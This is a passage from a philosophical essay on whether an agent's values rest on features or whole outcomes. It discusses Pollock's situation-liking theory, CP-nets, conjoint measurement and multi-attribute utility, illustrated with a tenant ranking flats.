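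If the tenant's preferences about the three features were independent, so that a balcony was always welcome, the statements would be enough to rank only 19 of the 28 pairs of flats. One flat would then count as better than another only if it was at least as good on every feature. The share of pairs that meet this condition falls as the number of features grows, to about 11 per cent with ten independent features and about 0.04 per cent with thirty.

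Dependence between features can help settle comparisons between outcomes, because a feature takes priority over the features that depend on it. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. The preferred soup depends on the main course, and the preferred wine depends on the soup. These preferences settle 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. They don't settle whether a meat course with the wrong soup and the wrong wine for that soup is better than a fish course with the right soup and wine.

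CP-nets can be about as compact as Pollock's store. If there are 150 features and the agent's preference about each depends on at most two others, the agent needs no more than 600 statements. But each additional feature that a preference depends on doubles the number of statements for that preference, so one that depended on twenty other features would need over a million.

Compact storage doesn't guarantee that the agent can use its preferences quickly. When the network has no cycles, the agent can easily find the best possible outcome by going through the features, parents first, and picking the preferred value of each. Comparing two given outcomes can be much harder, because the agent may have to search a very large number of sequences of improvements.

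*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that this comparison is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, including those with cycles. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and no known method is fast in every case. Cycles can arise from ordinary preferences. In the paper's example, a diner prefers red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but white wine with fish and fish with white wine. An agent with an additive store and few exceptions can compare any two outcomes more easily, by adding up two short lists of numbers.

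### What the agent has to store

Pollock could reply that CP-nets aren't enough for choosing under uncertainty. Boutilier and colleagues leave risk aside, and a CP-net, like any ordinal ranking, doesn't determine which gamble to choose. But an agent needs a cardinal measure because of uncertainty, and would need one even if its memory were unlimited.

Limited memory and uncertainty together support the view that the agent keeps a compact store from which it can calculate cardinal values, but they don't show that it must calculate them by adding. An agent that multiplied the values of features would need no more entries than one that added them. Another agent might store a value for each combination of light and balcony, and add the value of quiet to it. The pattern in the agent's values determines which of these formats is the most compact.

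In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), Pollock argues that it is "computationally impossible" for an agent's values to rest on preferences. This is correct if the preferences are stored as a list that ranks every outcome separately, at least for an agent that cares about as many features as Pollock supposes. It is too strong as a claim about preferences in general, since a CP-net consists only of preferences.

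Someone who thinks basic values attach to whole outcomes can accept this, because an agent can value whole outcomes without keeping a list of them. The tenant might imagine living in a particular flat and notice how appealing the prospect is. The tenant would then have to store whatever produces this reaction, but not the reaction to every possible flat. The mechanism would have to be compact, and it might respond to features, but it need not contain a separate value for any of them.

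A value also doesn't have to be basic to be worth storing. The tenant might once have worked out that ground-floor flats are bad because they tend to be noisy and dark, and now remember only the conclusion, since that is quicker than repeating the reasoning. Pollock himself thinks that the feature values a person stores derive from values of a different kind.

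## Do feature values rest on something more basic?

Pollock calls the agent's compact store of values an "evaluative database". He calls the values in it "primitive" because the agent can't calculate them from other entries. A primitive value need not be basic. The tenant's database might list 6 for quiet, a number the tenant can't calculate from other entries but could still have derived from something outside the database, as Pollock thinks people do.

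To find the basic values, Pollock looks for an attitude that we can't criticize by appealing to a further attitude. He considers desires, then likings for features, and finally "situation-liking", the degree of satisfaction a person feels with their present situation. He later calls this "state liking" in *Thinking about Acting*.

### Desires and likings can be mistaken

Pollock's main example is a woman who longs to travel abroad because she thinks she would enjoy it. When she goes, she finds the flights boring, hates the food, and is frightened to be among strangers who speak a foreign language. Her desire to travel disappears, and Pollock thinks she would be irrational if it didn't.

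She made two mistakes when she imagined travelling. She overlooked the cramped flights and the jet lag, and she misjudged whether she would like the food. The mistake about food matters more to the argument because it can also affect a desire for something as an end. Someone who wants to taste unfamiliar food for its own sake may find that they dislike it.

Some philosophers, following Henry Sidgwick, say that what has value is whatever a person would desire if they were fully informed. Pollock replies that some desires persist even with full information. Someone who smells a dish full of garlic can have an overwhelming desire to eat it, even though they know that it won't taste as good as they imagine and will upset their stomach. Conversely, Pollock knows that he always enjoys skiing, but knowing this doesn't make him want to go. He thinks the desire for the dish and the lack of desire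 to ski are both irrational because they don't match what the person would like.

In a second version of the story, the woman can afford to travel for years. She never enjoys a trip, but she is slow to notice this and says she really likes foreign travel. According to Pollock, she is right if she means that she has a favourable attitude to foreign travel, which he calls a "feature-liking", but wrong if she means that travelling tends to make her enjoy herself. The second claim is a causal generalization about her, and people can be ignorant of such generalizations about themselves. Once she finds out that she doesn't enjoy travelling, she should stop treating it as something good, so Pollock concludes that her feature-liking was not basic either.

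The example is convincing because this woman wants to travel for enjoyment. Another traveller might want to see the village her grandmother came from, without expecting to enjoy the trip or to look back on it with pleasure. If she hates the trip, that does not show that her desire was mistaken, because the desire did not depend on expecting enjoyment. The example shows that some feature values rest on expected liking, but Pollock needs all of them to.

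### A feeling with no object

When the traveller realizes that she dislikes being abroad, she has no further attitude to consult. Pollock therefore treats situation-liking as the "court of last appeal".

Pollock concludes that situation-liking is a feeling that varies in strength but has no object. Fear can also lack an object, as when a person just feels afraid, rather than afraid of a particular dog. Any object that situation-liking might have is hard to identify. The whole world the person lives in, including its past and future, doesn't change from day to day, yet a patient in a dentist's chair likes their situation less than they will tomorrow. The state of the world at a single instant does change, but the things people care about take time, and their satisfaction often depends on what they expect to happen next. The object could be a world together with a time, but Pollock calls this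 a technical trick that probably explains nothing.

In Pollock's account, situation-liking has no object, so a person's values for features and for outcomes are all derived. If it did have an object, that object would be something like a whole outcome, and Pollock would be close to saying that basic value attaches to outcomes.

In Pollock's account, features still affect situation-liking. Hunger, thirst, tiredness and pain change it without the person forming any belief, and beliefs come to influence it through conditioning. When several of these influences operate at once, they combine into one overall level of liking. So the mind responds to hunger and pain separately, but it doesn't store these responses as numbers that the person can use in a calculation.

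### How a feeling becomes a stored value

A feeling that changes from moment to moment can't serve directly as the value of a quiet flat. Pollock treats situation-liking as the rate at which value builds up, much as speed is the rate at which distance builds up. To evaluate an action, we add up the agent's situation-liking over time, from the action until the agent "ceases to function". He sees no reason to give later times less weight. The value stored for a feature is then:

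Value of a feature = expected total change in situation-liking that the feature causes

Suppose quiet raises the tenant's liking by 2 points throughout a tenancy that is equally likely to last two or four years.

Value of quiet: 0.5 × (2 × 2) + 0.5 × (2 × 4) = 6 point-years

A housewarming party might raise the tenant's liking by 20 points, but only for five hours, so it is worth about 0.01 point-years.

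People can't add up everything that will affect them for the rest of their lives. Pollock says they pick out a few features they expect to make a difference and assume everything else stays the same. If you are hungry and think about making a sandwich, you count the slight effort of going to the kitchen and making it, the pleasure of eating it and the relief from hunger.

A value calculated in this way depends on what the agent believes about causes. If the tenant learns that people stop noticing quiet after a year, the value of quiet drops from 6 to 2. Things that tend to accompany a feature but aren't caused by it don't affect its value. If most quiet flats are dark, quiet is worth less under Jeffrey's rule, which averages over the outcomes that have a feature, but not under Pollock's, because quiet doesn't cause the darkness.

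*Thinking about Acting* calls the process of learning these values "evaluative induction". In a review of the book, the philosopher Adam Morton finds the account plausible but points out that the process will work better in some environments than in others, and asks whether ordinary human environments suit it. For instance, a tenant whose flats have all been both quiet and light can't easily tell which feature made them pleasant.

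People also have a faster method. Pollock speculated that we acquire likings for features by imagining situations and noticing how we respond (Hitchcock 1999, *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*). This saves much reasoning, but it also led the traveller to expect she would like the food.

### Could an agent have basic values for features?

According to Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* (2002), Pollock's *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995) allows for a rational agent whose likings for features are fundamental. Such an agent would need a cardinal measure of those likings and a rule for combining them. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock describes building one by assigning it some values for features and letting it calculate the rest.

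He objects that the agent would need the concepts of those features from the start, whereas an agent in a complex environment has to learn most of its concepts. He therefore thinks the design suits only agents in narrow, predictable environments. For other agents, he finds it "hard to see" how any design without situation-liking could work, though he doesn't claim that none could. In the draft book *Rational Cognition*, he also says that human cognition may be only one of several good solutions to the same design problem.

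*Thinking about Acting* still holds that likings for states should generate likings for features, as Morton's review confirms. Its chapter "Feature-Based Evaluative Cognition" doesn't depart from this view, despite the title. The chapter comes after the one on evaluative induction and deals with how an agent calculates from its database.

The argument from concepts shows that people must acquire most of their feature values, but a person can acquire a value without deriving it from another. A child might learn to value honesty because it earned praise, and as an adult value it whether or not anyone approves. Praise would then explain how the adult came to value honesty, but the value would no longer rest on it. Pollock assumes that people add values to the database by a kind of inference. If conditioning can attach value directly to a belief, as he thinks it can, it could also give people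 feature values that they don't infer from anything.

### Is this hedonism?

In *Desire and Pleasure in John Pollock's Thinking about Acting*, Timothy Schroeder (2010) says Pollock elegantly demonstrates that desires must be more fundamental than preferences. This gives Pollock too much credit, since preferences can also be stored compactly, in a CP-net. Schroeder's main criticism is that Pollock accepts a form of psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately pursue only pleasure, without convincingly answering the philosophical and empirical objections to it.

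Pollock compares his theory to Jeremy Bentham's, which holds that only happiness has intrinsic value, though Bentham's theory was about what is good, not how people evaluate things. Pollock doubts that situation-liking is the same as happiness or enjoyment, and describes it as a mixture of all the positive feelings people can have. Hitchcock considers this broader notion an advantage because it can accommodate John Stuart Mill's preference for being Socrates dissatisfied over being a satisfied pig. A person might like their situation more as Socrates.

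The broader notion makes the theory harder to refute but also less informative. Pollock thinks the only precise way to describe situation-liking may be by its role, which is to provide the assessments of intrinsic value that people use to choose goals and plans. If we define it that way, it is trivially true that basic values come from situation-liking. The substantive claim is that a feeling with no object plays this role and that people can introspect it. Someone who thinks the tenant simply values quiet would deny that claim, and the traveller's story doesn't prove them wrong.

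Schroeder's own theory, in *Three Faces of Desire*, explains pleasure in terms of desire. On this theory, to feel pleasure is to sense that, on balance, more of what one desires is coming about. So the tenant enjoys the quiet because they wanted it. The theory can also explain the traveller's displeasure. She gets her foreign trip but loses comfort, familiar food and a sense of safety, which she also wants, so she senses that, on balance, she is getting less of what she wants.

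Another problem is that Pollock's objection to desires also applies to feelings. He says that informed desires can't be basic because a compulsion can survive full information, but a feeling can survive it too. A depressed parent may know that their child has recovered from an illness and feel no better. By Pollock's standard, the recovery has then added nothing to the value of the parent's situation. The parent might reasonably reply that the recovery matters a great deal and that their feelings are at fault. To agree, Pollock would need a standard beyond situation-liking.

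### What other people's lives are worth

Hitchcock calls Pollock's model egoistic because a sick baby's health affects a parent's decisions only through what the parent likes. People can still like things that don't benefit them, and most parents would like their situation more if the baby were well, quite apart from any inconvenience to themselves. But if a parent doesn't care whether the baby is sick, nothing in Pollock's theory allows us to criticize them, and Hitchcock concludes that Pollock's rational agent is "a monster", morally speaking.

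Hitchcock also calls the model "solipsistic", meaning only that its agents cannot communicate with one another. This is more a gap in the model than an objection to its account of value. Pollock recognizes a similar gap concerning morality. In *Rational Cognition*, he says that decisions about what to do need not rest entirely on self-interest. He adds that agents who live together have to cooperate and that moral constraints are presumably a solution, but he leaves open how to build them in.

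The indifferent parent is no easier to criticize if feature values are basic, because that parent's database would contain no value for the baby's health. The two views differ when a parent does care. Suppose a parent can save their child only by dying within the next minute. Without the child, the parent would live another thirty years with a liking of 2, on a scale where 0 is neutral, for a total of 60 point-years. If the parent saves the child, the total includes only one more minute. To outweigh 60 point-years, the parent's liking during that minute would have to exceed 31 million points.

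By Pollock's calculation, then, the parent should let the child die unless the parent's own life afterwards would be worse than neutral. But a parent for whom the child's survival has basic value can count that survival in full, even though they won't be alive to feel anything about it.

### The experience machine and a promise kept after death

Pollock has a way to make value depend on more than what a person actually feels. He introduces it to deal with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that can make the world seem any way you choose without your knowing you are inside it. Pollock imagines wanting to construct a unified field theory in physics, which is beyond his ability. The machine could convince him that he had succeeded, and he would be quite content. He says this gives him no reason to use it, because he wants to construct the theory, not just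 to think he has.

He therefore corrects for false and missing beliefs. How much a person likes their situation is a reason to value it that much, but the reason fails if they are misinformed. They should then value it as much as they would like it if they knew the truth about it. A correction has more authority the more mistakes it covers.

This correction sometimes goes too far. Someone enjoying a detective novel would enjoy it less if they knew who the murderer was, but that doesn't make reading it less valuable. Pollock corrects only for relevant facts, but he counts a missing belief as relevant if lacking it affected how much the person liked the thing, as it did here.

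Wishes about what happens after one's death are a harder test for Pollock's definition. Suppose a woman promises her brother that, when she dies, her lawyer will burn his letters unread. She wants the lawyer to burn them, and believing that it will happen isn't enough for her. But Pollock stops adding up her situation-liking before the letters are burned. The burning can't change how she feels, so by his definition it has no value for her. Only her peace of mind counts, and a lawyer who falsely promised to burn them could give her that too.

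With the correction, the burning does count. Suppose she has ten years to live, and her liking stays at 7 because she trusts the lawyer, who will lose her instructions. If she knew this, her liking would be 5. Her corrected total is therefore 50 point-years, compared with 70 if the lawyer keeps the promise, so the burning is worth 20. Pollock speaks of accurate information about the *current* situation, but he also says that people's satisfaction depends on what they expect to happen, so the correction should cover the future too. He would still have to change his definition of a feature's value, because the burning affects the corrected total without causing anything during her life.

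The result can also be too small. If she makes the promise an hour before she dies, the same 2-point difference lasts one hour and amounts to about 0.0002 point-years. Yet she may care about the letters as much as she would with ten years left. Pollock could call this irrational, but he is trying to explain how people evaluate things, and dying people do make promises and wills that matter greatly to them.

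Accepting the correction means granting that a pleasant feeling is not what people are ultimately after, since Pollock would refuse the contentment the machine offers. But he can still deny that the unified field theory has basic value for him, and say that its value derives from how he would feel, if he knew the truth, with the theory and without it. This reply is much less convincing for the promise, because what the woman would feel in her last hour is too little to explain how much she cares. A simpler explanation is that she values the burning of the letters in its own right, which is why the truth about the lawyer would upset her. Not every feature value has to be like hers, and the tenant may well value quiet only because of how it feels to live with it.

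## What scale must feature values be measured on?

The tenant must store a value for quiet that they can calculate with, whether they value quiet in its own right or only for how it feels to live with. Suppose they rank quiet first, then light, then a garden, then a balcony. If every feature has positive value and the values add, this ranking alone settles 110 of the 120 comparisons between the sixteen flats. For example, a quiet flat with a garden beats a light flat with a balcony, because quiet ranks above light and a garden ranks above a balcony.

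The other ten depend on how far apart the features are. One of them is the earlier comparison between a quiet flat with a balcony and a light flat with a garden, which these two sets of values decide in opposite ways:

| Values of quiet, light, garden, balcony | Quiet + balcony | Light + garden |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 5, 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 10, 9, 8, 2 | 12 | 17 |

### When the zero point matters

Even knowing the differences in value between features may not settle which option is better. Suppose quiet is worth 3, and light and a balcony are worth 1 each. A flat that is only quiet beats a flat with light and a balcony by 3 to 2. If we add 2 to every value, the quiet flat loses by 5 to 6. Both sets of numbers are equally good on an interval scale, because the differences between the features' values are the same. The ranking of the flats changes because one flat has two of the features and so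 gets the extra 2 twice.

The problem disappears if we describe every flat by exactly one level of each attribute. "Noisy", "dark" and "no balcony" then have values too, which we can set at 0. After we add 2 to all six values, the quiet flat scores 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 and the other flat scores 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, so the quiet flat still wins by one point. Adding a different constant for each attribute would also preserve this difference, since every flat would get each constant once. But the attributes must share a unit, because doubling the values for light alone would make the two flats tie.

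Pollock's database lists features rather than levels and treats anything unlisted as 0, so its values need a scale with a true zero. The scale has one because a feature's stored value is the change it causes in situation-liking, so 0 means no change.

Situation-liking also needs a zero when lives differ in length, because Pollock adds it up until the agent ceases to function. Ten more years at a liking of 5 total 50 point-years, and twenty more at 2 total 40. If we add 2 to every level of liking, the longer life has the higher total, 80 to 70. The measure that Ramsey and Savage derive from preferences doesn't fix this zero because, as Pollock notes, the measure is unique only up to a linear transformation. The agent would have to find the zero another way, for instance by asking at what level of liking an extra year would be neither worth having nor worth avoiding.

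### Measuring values with gambles

We can find out how far apart the tenant's values are by offering gambles. Ramsey proposed a method of this kind in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published another in 1944.

We can assign a utility of 1 to the flat with all four features and 0 to the flat with none. The tenant then chooses between a flat that is quiet but has none of the other three features, and a lottery that gives the best flat with probability p and the worst flat otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the utility of the quiet flat is the value of p at which the tenant is indifferent between the two.

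This method distinguishes the two sets of values in the table. If the values are 10, 6, 5 and 2, the best flat is worth 23, and the tenant should be indifferent when p is 10/23, or about 43 per cent. If they are 10, 9, 8 and 2, the best flat is worth 29, and the tenant should be indifferent when p is 10/29, or about 34 per cent. A tenant with the second set of values has more to gain from the lottery, so they accept worse odds.

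Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method uses known probabilities. Ramsey started instead from an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself and considers as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads. The value of a gamble on such an event is halfway between the values of its two prizes. Both methods require the agent's preferences to meet certain conditions. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, for example, a preference between two prospects must not change when we mix each with the same chance of a third. According to Narens and Luce's *Measurement* (1986), the large literature on this approach has led almost without exception to interval scales.

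We can work out a utility for each whole flat from the tenant's preferences between gambles. We can divide that utility into separate amounts for quiet, light and the other features only if those preferences meet a further condition.

### Measuring values with trade-offs

The tenant's choices between gambles may also depend on how they feel about risk, which has nothing to do with quiet or light. Trade-offs avoid this complication, but many scientists long doubted that they could yield a measurement. We measure length by laying rods end to end, and the length of the row is the sum of the rods' lengths. As Narens and Luce recount, the physicist Norman Campbell held that all fundamental measurement needs such an operation. In 1940, most members of a British scientific commission that included Campbell declared fundamental measurement impossible in psychology.

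Piling up goods doesn't measure their value the way laying rods in a row measures length. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, describe someone who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers.

The economist Gérard Debreu avoided the problem in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) by using one geometric result to derive cardinal utility both from gambles and from independent attributes. In 1964, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved a similar theorem from weaker assumptions. Their approach, *conjoint measurement*, uses a change in one attribute as a unit for measuring another.

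Bouyssou and Pirlot's main example is a consultant choosing an office. The consultant would accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20 if the share of clients living nearby rose from 70 to at least 78 per cent. If the share were already 78 per cent, it would have to rise to 88 per cent to make up for the same five minutes. These two increases are therefore worth the same to the consultant. If we score 70 per cent as 0 and 78 per cent as 1, then 88 per cent scores 2. We can repeat the question to build a "standard sequence" of equally valuable steps, like the marks on a ruler, and then use one of these steps to measure commuting time.

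This procedure gives consistent results only if the agent's preferences form a complete ranking and satisfy *independence*, another name for separability. Independence means that a level two options share does not affect the preference between them. The tenant who likes a balcony only in a light flat violates it.

With two attributes, independence isn't enough. Suppose two tenants, Ana and Ben, each rank nine flats, with 1 as the best, and the flats differ only in noise and light.

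| Ana's ranking | Bright | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Some traffic | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Noisy | 6 | 8 | 9 |

| Ben's ranking | Bright | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Some traffic | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Noisy | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Both rankings satisfy independence, since less noise is better at every level of light and more light is better at every level of noise. They differ only in the order of the seventh and eighth flats. If values add, two preferences that Ana and Ben share tell us that:

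traffic + bright > quiet + medium

quiet + dark > noisy + bright

When we add these inequalities, "quiet" and "bright" appear on both sides and cancel out, which leaves:

traffic + dark > noisy + medium

Ana's ranking agrees with this (7 against 8). It fits values of 11, 7 and 0 for the three levels of noise and 8, 2 and 0 for the three levels of light. Ben's ranking has the opposite order, so adding values for noise and light can't produce it. His ranking violates a condition called *double cancellation* and has the same structure as an example in Bouyssou and Pirlot.

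*Solvability* requires features to have enough levels for options to be matched exactly in value. If the consultant prefers office A to office B when 90 per cent of clients live near A, but prefers B when only 70 per cent do, then some percentage in between must make the two equally good. This version of the condition doesn't require every drawback to be one that can be made up for. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a firm that could invest in software or in cocaine, where perhaps no profit from cocaine would make up for the damage to the firm's image. Whether solvability holds depends on the range of available options as well as the agent's values, so anyone who defends additive values, as Schwarz does, can't just assume that it holds.

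The *Archimedean condition* rules out infinitely large differences in value. If we keep adding equal steps to a standard sequence, we must eventually pass any given level, unless the levels run out first.

### What the trade-offs determine

If an agent's preferences meet these conditions and both attributes matter to the agent, we can give each level of each attribute a value so that the sums of these values reproduce the agent's ranking. If at least three attributes matter, we don't need to assume double cancellation, provided that independence holds for groups of attributes as well as single ones.

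The preferences determine the values completely, except that we can multiply all the values by the same positive number and add a separate constant to the values for each attribute. Each attribute therefore has an interval scale, and the scales share a unit. Their zero points are arbitrary, like the starting date of a calendar, which doesn't affect the time between two dates. As we saw, arbitrary zero points do no harm when every option has exactly one level of each attribute.

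However, the theorem doesn't show that the agent adds values. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that we can always turn the sums into products without changing the ranking. If quiet is worth 3 and light 1, for example, we can replace them with 2³ = 8 and 2¹ = 2 and multiply. Physicists use the multiplicative form when they calculate mass as density times volume. So we can't tell from trade-offs alone whether light adds a fixed amount to the value of a flat or multiplies it.

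The theorem also doesn't cover the tenant's four yes-or-no features, because they have too few levels for exact matches. For additive values to exist in such cases, the preferences have to pass further tests, in which three or more comparisons together imply another. Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components* gives a ranking of sixteen options that satisfies independence and a version of double cancellation for exact ties but fits no additive values. No finite list of such tests is enough for finite sets of every size, but a computer can efficiently check whether additive values exist for any given set. If they exist, the preferences may determine them only loosely, as in Dietrich and List's health-care example.

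Flats usually have some attributes that vary continuously, such as rent and floor area, and others that don't, such as having a garden. Gonzales proves that solvability for two attributes can be enough for additive values, given some extra conditions. If some change in rent or floor area makes up exactly for the lack of a garden, the garden has a definite value on the same scale. If the garden is worth more than any available change in the other two, the preferences determine only a minimum value for it. Gonzales describes the resulting measure as "between ordinal and cardinal".

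Decision analysts rarely build standard sequences. The method relies on judgements of exact indifference between imaginary options, and an error in the first step carries over to many of the later ones.

### Strength of preference and attitudes to risk

Gambles and direct judgements of value can give different numbers for the same flat. Suppose a tenant says that moving from 40 to 60 square metres would be as great an improvement as moving from 60 to 80. If the smallest flat scores 0 and the largest 1, the middle one scores 0.5. But suppose the tenant is also indifferent between getting the middle flat for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the largest flat and a 30 per cent chance of the smallest. Measured with gambles, the middle flat scores 0.7. Dyer (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory (MAUT)*, emphasizes this distinction between how strongly people prefer one thing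 to another and what they prefer when there is risk.

The tenant may dislike risk, in which case 0.7 reflects that dislike as well as the value of space. Someone who thinks only choices measure value could reply that 0.7 is what the space is worth to the tenant, and that the remark about equal improvements has no clear meaning. In *V-comparing evaluations*, Bradley (2008) suggests how such remarks could have one. He argues that we can justify comparing the strength of preferences and desires by the part they play in causing action. For example, the tenant might be willing to give up the same number of free evenings for either improvement.

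An agent that maximizes expected utility has to use 0.7, because 0.5 would make it indifferent between the middle flat and an even gamble on the other two. Pollock's theory allows only one number, because it values an action only by the expected total of situation-liking. If the tenant's total liking in the middle flat would be halfway between the totals in the other two, the tenant should be indifferent to the gamble, apart from any worry or disappointment the gamble itself would cause. Pollock suggests that preferences between lotteries might one day give us a numerical scale for values, but by his own standard that method would give the wrong number for this tenant.

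### What a weight measures

Decision analysts often score each attribute from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Each weight measures the value of going from that attribute's worst level to its best, so it depends on what those two levels are. Bouyssou and Pirlot say that choosing weights by asking which attribute is more important is a common but critical mistake.

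Suppose a tenant values £100 off the monthly rent at 1 point and each minute off the walk to the station at 0.2 points.

| Shortlist | Range of rents | Range of walks | Weight of rent | Weight of walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rents | £900 to £1,000 (1 point) | 5 to 25 minutes (4 points) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Similar walks | £600 to £1,400 (8 points) | 5 to 10 minutes (1 point) | 0.89 | 0.11 |

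The weights differ greatly between the two rows, but the tenant's values are the same. If the tenant decided from the first shortlist that the walk "matters four times as much as the rent" and applied those weights to the second, a flat at £1,400 with a five-minute walk would score 0.8, and a flat at £600 with a ten-minute walk would score 0.2. The tenant would pay an extra £800 a month to save five minutes, even though the cheaper flat is better by 7 points on their own values.

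Similarly, "quiet matters more than light" has no definite meaning until we say how quiet, how light, and compared with what. A value for quiet is the value of a difference in noise, such as that between a quiet street and a main road.

### Magnitudes without numbers

People can't tell by introspection that they value quiet at 6. Pollock replies that they don't need numbers, because the mind can represent a quantity with another magnitude, which he calls an "analogue representation".

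His main comparison is with length. We can see that one line is longer than another, much longer, or twice as long, and we can judge that one length is the sum of two others, all without first estimating the lengths in centimetres. People can even look at three irregular shapes and draw a fourth whose area is roughly the average of the three. Doing this by measuring the areas and calculating would be extremely hard.

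Pollock attributes these abilities to special-purpose mental processes he calls "Q&I modules", for "quick and inflexible". A similar process lets us catch a ball without working out its path from the laws of motion. He thinks people evaluate plans the same way. They imagine what might happen, notice how much they would like each possibility, and "mush them all together" with a rough sense of how likely each one is. The result is an approximate expected value, though it isn't a number.

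Pollock observes that people can tell whether they like one thing a lot better than another or only a little better, and he says such comparisons make no sense if people can only rank things. Their ability to do this shows that they have more than a ranking, but "a little" and "a lot" could be two rough categories. To add the value of quiet to the value of light, the tenant needs magnitudes that combine consistently.

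Pollock also points out that people can often rate quantities on a scale from 1 to 10 with considerable consistency. But consistent ratings don't establish a cardinal scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens developed magnitude estimation, in which people give numbers to sensations such as loudness. Narens and Luce report that the results are quite systematic, but that Stevens's assumption that they form a ratio scale has proved extremely difficult to defend.

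Conjoint measurement offers a stricter test of the tenant's values. We could ask for preferences between flats and check them for double cancellation. Researchers in the 1970s used this kind of measurement to build standard sequences for loudness, which people also experience without numbers. If the tenant ranked the flats as Ben does, the values could not be magnitudes that add together. If the tenant ranked them as Ana does, they could be, but we still wouldn't know what the tenant's mind does with these magnitudes, because sums can be turned into products.

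Pollock's comparison also has a weak point. We can check our judgements of length by laying one rod against another, but we can correct the tenant's sense that quiet is worth twice as much as light only by comparing it with their other judgements and choices. Pollock notes that rulers depend on an earlier ability to judge length by eye, because we have to know that a ruler doesn't stretch when we move it. Once we have rulers, though, we can use them to correct the eye.

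### Values that resist a common scale

All these methods assume that the agent can rank every pair of options. Some philosophers deny that this is always possible, because they think some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common measure. *Values Compared* (Rabinowicz 2009) presents an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang that starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems to be the better artist. A Mozart who had lived a little longer and written another Requiem and a couple more operas would be slightly better than the real Mozart, but he still wouldn't seem better than Michelangelo. If the real Mozart and Michelangelo were equally good, anyone better than one would be better than the other, so they can't be equally good.

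Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equally good. To show that they are comparable, Chang imagines a sculptor who is clearly worse than Mozart and who improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. It seems that no single small step could make the sculptor and Mozart incomparable.

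Parity is a problem for any measure that gives each option one number, because two numbers are either equal or unequal. The tenant might face it when choosing between a quiet cottage and a light flat in the city. If taking £10 off the cottage's rent doesn't decide the choice, the two were probably not exactly equal before.

One reply is that these cases are merely vague. Perhaps one artist is better or they are equal, but it is indeterminate which. Rabinowicz finds the argument from small steps unconvincing for this reason, since it resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Chang has tried to show that vagueness can't explain all the cases, and Rabinowicz leaves the dispute open. The outcome may matter less for measurement than it seems, because a tenant whose values are vague doesn't have exact numbers either.

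Ranges of numbers can represent both possibilities. Rabinowicz develops the philosopher Joshua Gert's idea that one thing is better than another if preferring it is rationally required, and that two things are on a par if preferring either is permissible. We can model this with a set of permissible rankings. Suppose light is worth 6, a £10 cut in rent is worth 0.1, and any value from 4 to 8 is permissible for quiet. The cottage is then better than the city flat on some permissible values and worse on others, with or without the rent cut. But the cheaper cottage is better than the original cottage on all of them. Feature values that add can therefore produce the pattern Chang describes.

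On this account, a particular tenant can have exact feature values even when the options are on a par, since reasonable people can settle on different points in the permissible range. A tenant who hasn't settled on a point may lose money, as an example of Rabinowicz's suggests. If they have no settled preference between the city flat and the cottage at either rent, they might exchange the cheaper cottage for the flat, and then the flat for the cottage at its original rent. They would end up with the same cottage and pay £10 more for it. A tenant who had settled on 5 for quiet would have made the first exchange and refused the second.

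## When can feature values be added, and what can be done when they interact?

A tenant who values quiet at 6 and light at 3 can value a flat with both at 9 only if neither feature changes what the other is worth. We can't tell whether this is so from the tenant's trade-offs between quiet and light, because we can turn sums into products without changing the ranking of the flats. We can learn more from the tenant's choices between gambles.

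*Multi-attribute utility theory* uses such choices to work out which aggregation rule fits an agent. Its main developers include Peter Fishburn, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. As Keeney (1975) explains in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, much of the theory derives the form that a person's utility function must have if a particular assumption about their preferences is true. An analyst should then check the assumption with the person.

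The theory assumes that two outcomes with the same level of every attribute are equally good. Fishburn (1977) warns against taking this assumption lightly in *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories*, because a list of attributes can leave out aspects of the whole. For example, a tenant may feel at home in only one of two flats that match on every item on their list.

### Three kinds of independence

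*Preferential independence* concerns outcomes that are certain. Two attributes are preferentially independent of the others if the agent's preferences among combinations of the two don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. For example, a tenant who would pay £50 more for a walk ten minutes shorter would do so whether the flat was light or dark. If there are at least three attributes and every pair meets this condition, we can rank sure outcomes by adding the values of their attributes, provided the other conditions for measuring trade-offs also hold.

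Keeney describes J. G. Roche's study of a small school district that had to divide its budget among English, science, mathematics and social studies. Roche first checked that each pair of subjects was preferentially independent of the others for the nine people whose preferences he assessed. This justified adding values for the four subjects. Keeney warns that such a sum may not suit decisions that involve uncertainty.

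The values of two attributes can add even when the rate of exchange between them varies. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, objects that an additive rule fixes this rate, while the money that would make up for losing some air surely depends on how much air you have left. The objection applies only to a rule that multiplies the amount of each attribute by a fixed weight. If the value of air rises steeply at first and then levels off, the rate changes with the amount of air, even if the values of air and money are added.

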